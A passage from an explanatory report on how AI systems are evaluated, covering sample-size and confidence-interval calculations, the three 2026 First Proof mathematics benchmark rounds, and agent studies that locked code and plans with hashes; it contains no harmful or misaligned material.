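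*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a procedure for deciding whether a company should deploy an AI system, recommends McNemar's test, with a Holm correction when there are several comparisons. The correction sets stricter thresholds for smaller p-values. With five comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on until one fails.

### Choosing the number of tasks before the lock

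The number of tasks largely determines how precise the result can be. The table gives the width of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval in percentage points, assuming independent tasks.

| Tasks | Half passed | About 90% passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 44 | 31 |
| 20 | 46 | 30 | 17 |
| 30 | 37 | 24 | 12 |
| 50 | 29 | 18 | 7 |
| 72 | 24 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 13 | 4 |

Subgroup scores are less precise than the overall score because they are based on fewer tasks. Yang's system passed 19 of its 24 hardest tasks, which gives an interval of 58% to 93%. A team that wants to make a claim about hard tasks has to include enough of them to get the precision that claim needs.

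Thulin gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to reach an expected width d. With p as a guess at the true rate and q = 1 − p, it is

n = [2z²pq + 2z√(z²p²q² + d × pq) + d] / d²

rounded up. For a width of 20 points, the formula gives 106 tasks if the team expects a score of 50%, and 45 if it expects 90%. Halving the width to 10 points takes about 404 tasks in the first case. A guess of 50% is the cautious choice, since it gives the largest n, but Thulin considers it needlessly cautious in most cases. The width should not be split into equal margins, because the interval is usually lopsided. Yang's extends almost 10 points below the score and about 6 above it.

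If the claim involves a threshold, the team should instead calculate how many passes the claim requires. A system has to pass at least 27 of 40 tasks for a two-sided 95% interval to show that it passes more than half of all tasks. A system with a true rate of 70% has a 70% chance of doing so. With 60 tasks, it needs at least 39 passes, and its chance rises to about 84%. A team that skips this calculation may find out only after the lock that its test was unlikely to support the claim even if the claim was true.

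Ali and colleagues use a simpler formula, n = z²p(1 − p)/δ², where δ is the gap between the minimum acceptable score and the score that would justify wider use. With p at 85% and a gap of 5 points, the formula gives 196 tasks. But they base decisions on the less favourable end of the interval, so with 196 tasks, a system whose true rate is 5 points above a threshold would clear it only about half the time. An 80% chance of clearing it would require about 400 tasks.

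They also recommend collecting more data when an interval includes both thresholds. In a locked test, the organisers have to fix in advance when they may add tasks and how the analysis will account for the extra look at the data. Otherwise the ordinary interval would no longer have its stated coverage.

The last step is to multiply the number of independent tasks by the design effect. Suppose a team expects a score of 90%, wants an interval 20 points wide, and so needs 45 independent tasks. If each author writes six tasks and ρ is 0.1, the team needs 68 tasks and 12 authors. If ρ is 0.3, it needs 113 tasks and 19 authors. With two tasks per author and ρ still at 0.3, it needs only 59 tasks, but 30 authors.

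## First Proof: three batches of unpublished mathematics problems

First Proof is a series of tests in which research mathematicians check whether AI systems can prove new results without human help. For each batch, the organisers collect ten problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so no model can have read the answers. They ran batches in February, June and October 2026, and tightened the rules as they went.

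### February: ten problems and no referees

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first batch on February 6, along with encrypted answers that the authors planned to reveal a week later. Until then, anyone could try the problems with any system and any amount of human help. The problems came from the eleven authors' own research and had proofs of about five pages or less. Unlike CASP, this batch had no independent assessors.

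The First Proof paper says that the first batch should not count as a benchmark, because it had no grading scheme and ten problems were too few. The two later batches also have only ten problems each, but they have referees, and the organisers call both benchmarks.

OpenAI posted answers to all ten problems on February 14 and thought at least five were probably right. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model was still in training that week, so the system was not frozen. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, or asked it to expand a proof after hearing from experts. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to publish. OpenAI conceded that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

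Picking the best attempt separately for each problem can inflate a score more than picking the best complete run. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three independent attempts give it a 66% chance of solving it at least once, and an expert who recognises the correct answer will pick it. Experts don't always recognise which answers are correct, though. OpenAI at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, then changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

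According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check. They also could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own. For the next batch they set up a non-profit foundation, ran every system themselves and hired referees.

### June: the organisers run every system

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers collected problems between March and May, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September, and not to discuss the problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of a query or its answer. For the first batch, the organisers had only opted out of having their queries used for training, so Google still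 kept the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

Each contributor also wrote a "pre-registered statement" about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. These statements contain no plan for scoring or analysis, so they are not pre-registrations in the usual sense, but they make it harder to dismiss a problem as easy after a system solves it. For example, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy wrote that problem 6, which two systems later solved, had taken them four to five months of serious effort.

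In late April the contributors tried their problems on several models under zero data retention, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models included versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of them solved any of the ten problems that the organisers eventually chose. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available with zero data retention, so nobody tried it. The organisers dropped two candidate problems at this stage because the models found published results that quickly gave the answer. A human expert also checked each contributor's solution.

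The organisers accepted only systems that the public could use or rebuild. This excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The scores therefore describe the systems publicly available in May 2026, not the best that companies had. Teams could prepare on other problems. The team behind ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, asked mathematicians for practice problems and received 30 within days.

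For the test, the organisers started a fresh rented server for each system, copied in the code and the ten problems, and allowed one run of at most 24 hours. Nobody could prompt the system again. The servers had internet access so that the systems could call their models and fetch papers.

Thirty referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to grade the answers. Each answer carried a random animal name and went to two or three specialists, who gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two ratings counted as a pass. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to imagine an expert fixing the error. If the referee would not need to check the fix, the revision was minor. A correct proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly written.

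Grading was not fully blinded, because the editors, who made the final decisions, knew which system had written each answer. This does not seem to have affected the scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation, and a simple majority vote would have passed and failed the same answers.

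### Who passed what in June

Seven problems were each passed by at least one system, and no system passed problems 4, 8 or 10. The table gives the editors' decisions, with exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Problems passed | Score | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 of 10 | 19–81% | $4,799 |
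| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 of 10 | 19–81% | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 7 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness, which ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost.

ProofCouncil's score depends on how one treats problem 6. Repeated errors from OpenAI's service used up the time the harness allowed, so ProofCouncil returned no answer. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed, because it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's passing answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, according to a footnote. The Princeton team found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its system's calls, and the editors graded that system's answers as they stood.

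The organisers dealt with technical trouble in three ways. If a failed first attempt counts as a failure, ProofCouncil scores 6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scores 4. If both get a retry, they probably score 7 and 5. The published scores of 6 and 5 mix the two rules. A rule for missing answers, fixed before the run, would have avoided this inconsistency without anyone guessing what ProofCouncil would have written.

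Published accounts of the scores also disagree. Castelvecchi gives ProofCouncil 6 and ranks UCLA second, ahead of OpenAI, although those two had equal scores. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "four to five", and attributes the ranges to uncertainty about what counts as a minor revision. In an October press release, First Proof (2026) says ProofCouncil's 9 passes in the third batch were two more than before, which is true only if the missing answer counts as a pass.

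Castelvecchi's headline has a different flaw, because no humans took the test. Mathematicians had already solved all ten problems, but only because the organisers accepted no unsolved ones, and some had spent months on a proof.

A pass can be hard to define. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about random sums always holds. The contributors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that a full answer might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil did not find their argument, but it proved the inequality for other values of p, including a family that the referees thought was new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, which counted as a pass even though the answer was incomplete.

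### October: penalties for wrong answers

The third batch, with proofs of up to 12 pages, followed the same general plan. The organisers ran five systems between October 2 and 5, and thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June, a correct proof that failed to credit its sources had passed with minor revisions.

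The correctness score runs from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counts as a pass. A system that submits nothing for a problem gets zero for it. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

| System | Main models | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% |
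| GPT-6 Astra | No harness | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five problems and passed three of the other five. Humanize submitted answers with major errors throughout. The number of passes gives no credit for declining, because a blank and a wrong answer both count as not passed. The average score would distinguish the two, so organisers who want systems to decline problems they can't solve should report it next to the number of passes.

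With only two or three referees per answer, one referee can decide whether it passes. GPT-6 Astra passed a problem about geodesic boundaries, the only one that ProofCouncil failed, with an average score of 0.67. If there were three referees and one had scored it one point lower, the average would have been 0.33, and Astra would have passed six problems instead of seven.

The separate scores also show that the systems remain weak in citation and exposition. First Proof reports that only 4 of Astra's 10 answers had adequate citations, against 7 of 10 for ProofCouncil. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. These weaknesses matter to a mathematician who has to check or reuse a proof, even if the proof is correct.

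First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. Abouzaid and colleagues write that this money does not pay the editors or directors. The published answers, logs and referee reports let outsiders check the grading for favouritism.

### Does 9 beat 7?

First Proof concludes from these results that extra computing can significantly improve on a single query to GPT-6 Astra. The two additional passes could have been luck, which matters because ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the ten problems and Astra cost $36.

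Both systems attempted the same problems, so the McNemar test is the right comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues' account of the scores, ProofCouncil alone passed three problems and Astra alone passed one. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur 62.5% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence of a difference, but ten problems can reveal only a very large gap, so the systems may still differ.

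MerLean also uses GPT-6 Astra, yet it passed three fewer problems than Astra alone. ProofCouncil may well be a better harness, but one favourable comparison is not enough to show that a harness improves the results.

Larger gaps are more convincing. ProofCouncil passed nine problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize passed none that ProofCouncil failed (p = 0.004). Astra passed seven problems and Humanize none (p = 0.016), while ProofCouncil passed nine and Siege three (p = 0.031). But after a Holm correction for all ten possible pairs of the five systems, only the difference between ProofCouncil and Humanize remains significant.

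Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. First Proof infers that open-weight systems lag much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks. The referees thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This suggests that Humanize lagged by at least ten months, but the estimate is based on the referees' impressions, not on a run of the older model. With only one such entrant, it is also unclear whether the lag came from the model or the harness. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in the fourth batch, in January 2027, to learn how they fail.

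Exact intervals assume independence, which is more plausible here than in Yang's benchmark because the June problems came from ten different fields and ten different groups of contributors. But the intervals do not account for how the organisers chose the problems.

### Problems that other models had failed

The June scores cover ten problems, all of which several strong models had failed to solve in 30-minute trial queries. If a system could solve 10 of 20 candidate problems, and the organisers dropped 6 of those 10 because a similar model had already solved them, the system would solve 4 of the remaining 14. It would score 29%, although it could solve half of the submitted problems.

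The actual effect was probably smaller, since the organisers dropped only two problems after the trial queries. If they had kept both and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved them, it would have scored 7 of 12, or 58% instead of 50%.

The trials may have distorted the ranking more than the scores. Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the trials, so it was tested on ten problems that its base model had already failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not in the trials, so it did not have this disadvantage. CASP's 2026 targets have a similar bias against AlphaFold 3.

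Organisers need a way to check whether a problem's answer is already in the literature. They could use the trials only for that check and keep any problem that a model solves by its own reasoning. They could also publish the results on every candidate problem, including rejected ones, so readers can judge how much the selection matters.

### A new problem with a known method

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz. In 2025 he published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip of paper joined end to end with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for the same limit on bands made of triangles that stretch and shrink in a prescribed way.

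In his pre-registered statement, Schwartz wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument. Three systems passed, all by translating his argument. ProofCouncil's answer followed his paper line by line in places and used his labels for the parts of the figure, but did not cite him. The referees still passed it because the mathematics was right.

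Nobody had published the answer to problem 2, so the systems could not have memorised it, but they could have seen nearly all of the method. Whether that spoils the problem depends on what the test should measure. Mathematicians often adapt a known proof to a new setting and would value a tool that does this reliably. A test of whether AI can find new ideas should exclude the problem, which gives ProofCouncil 5 of 9 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 4 of 9.

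Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature. The pattern is plausible, but ten problems are too few to establish it, and problem 10 does not fit. No system passed that problem, although its solution adapts a published argument about groups to objects called von Neumann algebras.

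Problem 5 shows that at least one system could do more than translate. The task was to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour, which had taken the contributors four to five weeks. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, using a different approach from the contributors and establishing a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

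### Comparing June with October

ProofCouncil passed 6 problems in June and 9 in October, but the two scores are on different scales.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal discussion | One verdict in four categories | Three separate scores |
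| Requirement for a pass | None set | Minor revisions or better | Average correctness of 0.5 |

An answer that the June editors would have passed with minor revisions might average above or below 0.5 under the October rules. Combining the rounds into 15 passes in 20 would narrow the interval, but the combined pass rate would have no clear meaning. The models had also changed between rounds. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that comparisons between generations of models have to account for changes in prompts, tools, computing budgets and protection against contamination.

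Even if the rules had stayed the same, the rise from 6 to 9 could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which compares pass rates on different sets of tasks, gives p = 0.30. For OpenAI's models, which rose from 5 to 7, it gives p = 0.65. The newer models are probably better, as other tests suggest, but we can't tell from these two scores how much of the gain came from the models rather than the choice of problems.

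First Proof could separate the two by running a June system on the October problems, much as CASP's assessors used ColabFold as a baseline. It has published the code, but the comparison would be possible only if OpenAI still offered the older model.

Comparisons within a round remain valid when the rules change between rounds, because both systems face the same problems and graders. In June, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed one that ProofCouncil failed, the problem with the missing answer. Adding the October split of 3 to 1 gives 5 to 2 in favour of the harness over OpenAI's model alone (p = 0.45), or 5 to 1 if the problem with the missing answer is excluded (p = 0.22). After two rounds, the evidence for the harness is a little stronger but still weak.

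### Tests after the answers are public

Once the organisers publish a batch, anyone can run a system on it, but most of the safeguards no longer apply. Jiang and colleagues did this with Ansatz, a harness that stores partial results and builds on them over long runs. Their team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shares members with the team behind the UCLA entry in June.

The researchers ran Ansatz on the June problems in mid-September, three months after the solutions came out, and reported 10 passes out of 10. The best official score had been 6. Ansatz solved eight problems under a time limit of about six hours each. The researchers then lifted the limit for the other two. On problem 4, they also made the system consult a model about its overall strategy, and it solved the problem. On problem 3, it produced only a partial answer, which they counted as a pass. There is some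 precedent for this, since the referees in June had also passed a partial answer to problem 3. But the score could be 8, 9 or 10 depending on choices that people made after the first results were in.

The grading also differed. In the official test, human specialists checked every proof without knowing which system had produced it. For Ansatz, a language model decided whether each proof was complete, and separate sessions compared its conclusions with the published answers. Jiang and colleagues state that this differs from expert validation.

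They kept the published answers out of the solving sessions and turned off web search. This prevented lookup, but the answers could still have been in the training data if any model in the system was trained on text published after June 10.

On the October problems, Ansatz used GPT-6 Astra, which was available before the test began. Training leakage is therefore unlikely unless OpenAI updated the model in the meantime. Ansatz solved nine problems, as graded by its own model, and they were the same nine that ProofCouncil had passed. It solved one of them only after the researchers again lifted the time limit. They warn against ranking the two systems on these results because no expert has graded Ansatz's proofs.

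One of the researchers' own experiments shows how lenient a model can be as a grader. Agents in one version of Ansatz reviewed their own work and rejected 3 of 831 intermediate results. A fresh model then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The researchers chose many of the 206 deliberately, so the rejection rate does not apply to the other accepted results. The second check, which involved no human referee, also overturned the solution to one of the seven problems that this version had supposedly solved.

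## Agent studies that froze their code, systems and decision rules

First Proof's organisers could enforce their rules because they ran every system themselves. Most researchers who test AI agents run their own experiments under rules they wrote, with no outside organiser to enforce them. In four papers from autumn 2026, teams tried to follow their own rules, but three of the four departed from their plans and reported the changes.

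### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The most widely used one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string.

Suppose a team's whole plan is one digit, the number of attempts each system gets. The hash of a file containing only "1" begins with 6b86b273, and the hash of a file containing only "2" begins with d4735e3a. The team publishes the first hash, runs the test and then releases the file. Readers hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. If the team had switched to two attempts along the way, the new file's hash would not match.

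A reader could uncover such a short plan early by hashing each digit until one matched. Teams prevent this by adding a long random string (a salt) to the file before hashing it and releasing the salt later. A salt is essential when a team commits to a random seed, the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices, because a computer can quickly try millions of seeds.

### A lock on 167 files

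In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) used hashes to lock a test of how well AI agents run slow, irreversible experiments. Each agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. A crop takes 180 days, so the agent gets about two rounds of crops to learn which climate settings earn the most. It then recommends one set of settings, and a private program scores it in weather the agent has not seen.

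On 48 new sites, three low-cost language models averaged between €28.02 and €29.62 per square metre. A conventional optimisation program averaged €33.62, which was €3.99 to €5.60 more than the models. A standard grower's setting, used without any experiments, earned €29.34. The comparison favours the program because, unlike the language models, it started from the standard setting and used a statistical model fitted to earlier simulated sites.

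Before the main run, Ding and Feng recorded the hashes of 167 files, the prompts, the model and provider identities, and the computing environment. The launch program checked everything against these records and would not start the run if anything differed. They also used salted hashes to commit in advance to two random seeds. One seed generated the 48 test sites, and the other chose which finished runs to use in a follow-up experiment. Without these commitments, they could have generated several sets of sites and kept the one with the best results.

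The commitments do not rule out trying several seeds before committing to one. Taking the seed from a source that nobody on the team controls, such as a future lottery draw, would prevent this. Ding and Feng have also kept both seeds secret so that later studies can use the same sites. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check the seeds against the hashes.

Ding and Feng left the pre-registration documents out of the first lock. They recorded the documents' hashes later, from a version of the project that they had uploaded before the run. This hardly weakens the evidence about what they ran, because editing a document could not have changed the locked code, prompts or seeds. They also fixed the statistical tests by locking the analysis code before any scores existed. The evidence is weaker for anything that only the documents contained, such as how the team meant to interpret the results. The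 hosting site's copy could settle any doubt if the upload was public, but otherwise readers have to rely on the team's account.

An earlier decision to change the baseline had more effect on the headline result. The original plan used a simpler optimisation program as the baseline. On eight pilot sites, that program did €7.30 worse than the standard grower's setting, so Ding and Feng replaced it before running anything on the test sites. They reasoned, sensibly, that a baseline that does worse than running no experiments is a poor one. But the language models ended close to the standard setting, so they would probably have beaten the original baseline, and freezing the study could not establish which comparison was right.

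### Code that does not follow the plan

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents notice, before acting, that information they have already read has changed. The team locked its plan and code but found that the two disagreed. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment whose location changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 cases without help, in 2 when the page included a reminder to check the location, and in 15 when the page showed the new location.

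Their launch program also compared hashes, covering 29 parts of the code repository, the software environment and the requested model. In an earlier experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, however, the code never enforced one registered rule, which excluded any run in which the model did not receive the review information as a screenshot. In three failed runs, Sonnet received the information as text but did not open the screenshot.

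Kadu and colleagues counted those three runs and reported 6 successes in 10. Under the registered rule, the score would have been 6 in 7, and the rule would have excluded more runs than the plan allowed them to replace. They redefined the rule after seeing the results and printed both versions. Their choice is easier to accept because it gave the lower success rate. A matching hash would not have revealed the problem, because it shows only that the code is unchanged, not whether it does what the plan requires.

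They also locked the wording of their conclusions, which most plans leave open. Before the results came in, they wrote a sentence for each possible outcome, and a program later chose the one that applied. They still narrowed some of the wording afterwards. For example, they had planned to describe a success on a second task as showing that the method "transfers to a second domain", but they dropped that claim from the published version.

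### Repairing a mistake after the lock

Partway through the SlowLab run, Ding and Feng found that their software was passing inputs to two tools in the wrong order, so the tools used one climate setting in place of another. One tool was the statistical model inside the baseline program. The other, available to any agent, predicted a growing crop's final profit. The error affected all 192 of the baseline's runs and 26 of the language models' runs.

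The locked code contained this error. Ding and Feng fixed it, made a new lock and reran the affected work from the point of the error, with the same sites and seeds. They chose the baseline's search range again, using the rule they had set beforehand, and then ran the locked analysis once on the corrected data.

| Model | Original gap to the baseline (€ per m²) | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −3.09 (p < 0.001) | −5.60 (p < 0.001) |
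| MiMo V2.6 Flash | −2.05 (p = 0.044) | −4.71 (p < 0.001) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −1.43 (p = 0.29) | −3.99 (p < 0.001) |

The repair strengthened the main finding, mostly by raising the baseline's average from €31.10 to €33.62. Favourable corrections made after seeing results warrant caution, but this one is convincing because the wrong order is a matter of fact, not judgment. On separate development data, the wrong order had roughly doubled the prediction tool's error at day 90. The repair also eliminated another set of significant results, which had suggested that the language models were worse at interpreting evidence from finished runs. Without the correction, all three models still trailed the baseline, two of them significantly.

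### A confirmatory run that left its plan

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) first ran a different experiment from the one they had registered. They study whether an agent's score reflects the model or the harness and scorer around it. In their earlier benchmark, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable simulated service. The harness retried failed requests and removed duplicates by itself, and the scorer checked the form of the answer instead of its content. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

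In the original set-up, seven models tied on one task. Zhang and colleagues then changed the harness so that the models had to do the work themselves, and changed the scorer so that it compared their records with the true ones. With both changes, the models' average scores ranged from 0 to 1. Changing only the scorer left all seven tied, and when only the harness changed, the scorer still gave credit for wrong records.

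On June 17, 2026, they froze a plan for a further experiment. They expected faults that worsen as an agent makes progress to do more harm than constant faults of the same average severity. Under the plan, an agent would make all the decisions, and the outcome would be the original scorer's final score.

In the run they first treated as confirmatory, the researchers used an agent that could decide only whether to retry or skip a failed page. They also changed the outcome to the share of true records that the agent fetched. The average difference was zero for each of three models. This result provides little evidence about the hypothesis, because a model could affect its score only by skipping a page, and no model did so in any of the 120 attempts.

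Zhang and colleagues disclosed both changes and then ran the experiment as registered, with 20 runs per model under each kind of fault. A positive difference means the worsening faults did more harm.

| Model | Difference under the registered scorer | p-value | Difference when scored against the true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.005 | 0.39 | Not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.016 | 0.17 | About zero |
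| GPT-5 | +0.011 | 0.034 | About zero |

The plan counted the hypothesis as confirmed if at least one frontier reasoning model showed the effect, so GPT-5's result confirmed it. But GPT-5's records were equally accurate under both kinds of fault, and the difference in its scores came entirely from parts of the scorer that do not measure accuracy. The difference could also be due to chance, because the rule did not correct for testing three models. Multiplying the smallest p-value by three to correct for this gives 0.10.

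Zhang and colleagues were right to report the confirmation and explain why readers should not believe it. In their limitations section, however, they confusingly call the first run's null result "the pre-registered result". Their plan classed any run that deviated from it as exploratory, so the registered result is the small positive one. The weak points were the scorer and the decision rule, both of which were in the original plan.

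### Eight wins, no losses and twelve tests

The second task in EnvOS is to approve an insurance claim. The reimbursement limit changes after the agent has read it, and the correct payment is the eligible amount or the new limit, whichever is smaller. Kadu and colleagues prepared ten sealed claims and ran each model on every claim twice. In one run, a review step showed the current policy again before approval, and in the other it did not.

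| Model | Correct without the review step | Correct with it | Claims on which only one run succeeded | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8, all with the step | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5, all with the step | 0.063 |

Without the review step, Opus 5 looked up the policy again unprompted in all ten runs, so adding the step could not raise its rate. Sonnet 5 looked it up again in only one. For Sonnet, the registered sign test gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.0078, which is significant at the 5% level.

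Because the paper contains other tests, Kadu and colleagues also applied a Holm correction across twelve tests. Sonnet's p-value is the third smallest, so the correction multiplies it by ten, to 0.078, which is no longer significant. The main clinic result, that showing Opus the new location worked better than reminding it to check, remains significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.003.

The verdict on Sonnet depends on the list of tests, which Kadu and colleagues settled only after seeing the insurance results. Some of the twelve tests on the list were never run. If the list had contained eight tests, including the same two smaller p-values, Sonnet's corrected p-value would have been 0.047. The registered test is therefore the proper confirmatory result, but the later correction is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The step probably did help Sonnet on these ten claims, but they all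 came from one generator, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of approval. A team that expects to run a dozen tests should fix the list when it freezes its code, systems and decision rules.

Kadu and colleagues also disclosed an error in the confidence interval for Sonnet's 80-percentage-point improvement. The registered method adjusts for correlation between paired runs only when there is enough evidence of it, and here there was not. Their program used a related method that adjusts anyway, and labelled it with the registered method's name. It gave an interval of 39 to 91 points instead of the correct 37 to 92. They had fixed the same error elsewhere in their code but not here. In a dated correction, they give both intervals and note that no conclusion depends on them.

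### Tasks written after the freeze

In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent, which helps engineers run large language models efficiently. They examined whether drawing on an organised store of papers, code and past experiments leads to better decisions. The agent can also call a simulator to estimate how a configuration will perform. On the held-out tasks, it scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.62 for a standard agent with the same simulator.

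The benchmark has 72 tasks. The team used 24 for tuning and held out the other 48. The team wrote and sealed 33 of the held-out tasks before freezing the systems, and three researchers from outside the team wrote the remaining 15 after the freeze.

The 15 later tasks are stronger evidence because of when they were written and who wrote them. The first 33 existed while the team was still adjusting its prompts and settings, so readers have to trust that those tasks stayed sealed. The team could not have tuned the system to the later 15, which had not been written yet. People close to a project also tend to write the kinds of tasks they built the system for, even if no developer ever sees those tasks. Twelve of the 72 tasks were adapted from how people already used NoeVera.

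NoeVera led the standard agent by 0.18 on all the held-out tasks (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23) and by 0.14 on the outsiders' tasks alone (0.08 to 0.20), which are the stronger evidence. These figures imply a lead of about 0.20 on the remaining tasks.

The outsiders' tasks are too few to show whether that drop is real. The overall score leaves out six of the 15 because their reference answers come from the same simulator that the agents use, so the figure of 0.14 is based on nine tasks, four of which carry half the weight. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the nine tasks were independent, although only three people wrote them. Still, the results on these tasks suggest that NoeVera's lead is not just a product of tasks written inside the project.

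Even with the systems frozen, the comparison was not entirely fair. On tasks about revising a decision when the evidence changes, NoeVera without the simulator led the standard agent by 0.25. When Guha Neogi and colleagues gave the standard agent NoeVera's instructions for writing its final answer, the lead fell to 0.08 (p = 0.004). Most of the original gap therefore came from a page of instructions that any agent could use.

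### Self-kept locks and outside locks

Guha Neogi and colleagues give no date or hash for the seal or the freeze, so readers have only their word that the 33 tasks stayed sealed. The other three teams left more evidence, but they too mostly enforced their own seals and freezes. Self-enforcement works well for catching accidental breaches but is much weaker protection against a team that decides to make an exception.

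One episode in the EnvOS study illustrates both points. On September 24, 2026, someone edited the program that generates the paper's text, which changed the hash of a sealed rule. The launch program then blocked a clinic experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 from resuming, and the experiment was stalled for about nine hours. Under the plan, such a failure was final, but the team restored the file, resumed the experiment and disclosed this as a deviation. By the deadline, only 21 of the experiment's 51 runs were complete, so the team drew no conclusion from it. Resuming was probably harmless, but the team was able to override its own lock, whereas an outside coordinator could have refused to let the experiment resume.

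For the Gemini experiment on insurance claims, Kadu and colleagues sent the hash of their plan to FreeTSA, an outside service that signs a hash together with the current time. The signature shows that the plan existed by 21:36 UTC on September 24. The first request to Gemini followed at 21:47 according to the team's own log, so an outsider would also need Google's records to confirm that the plan came first. The team acknowledges that they had already read Claude's results on the same ten claims when they wrote the plan, so the claims were not new to them.

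A timestamp also doesn't limit the number of plans. A team could timestamp one plan that predicts an improvement and another that predicts none, then publish whichever turned out to be right. The problems that an outside holder can prevent depend on the kind of holder.

| Who holds the lock | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The team alone | The released files match the team's own hashes | The date of the hashes, and that the team made no other plans |
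| A timestamp service | The plan existed by a certain time | That the test began later, and that the team made no other plans |
| A public registry | The plan's date and contents, and any other plans the team made public there | That the test began later, and that the team reports every run |
| An independent coordinator who holds the tasks and runs the systems | The coordinator's own account of every run and every change | The coordinator's honesty and care |

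Even a small team can timestamp its plan, which takes minutes and costs almost nothing. A timestamp would have settled most of the doubt about SlowLab's pre-registration documents. Hiring a coordinator takes far more time and money, and makes the most sense when a team is testing a system it built, as with NoeVera.

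## The August 2026 double-blind test of a Gemini model

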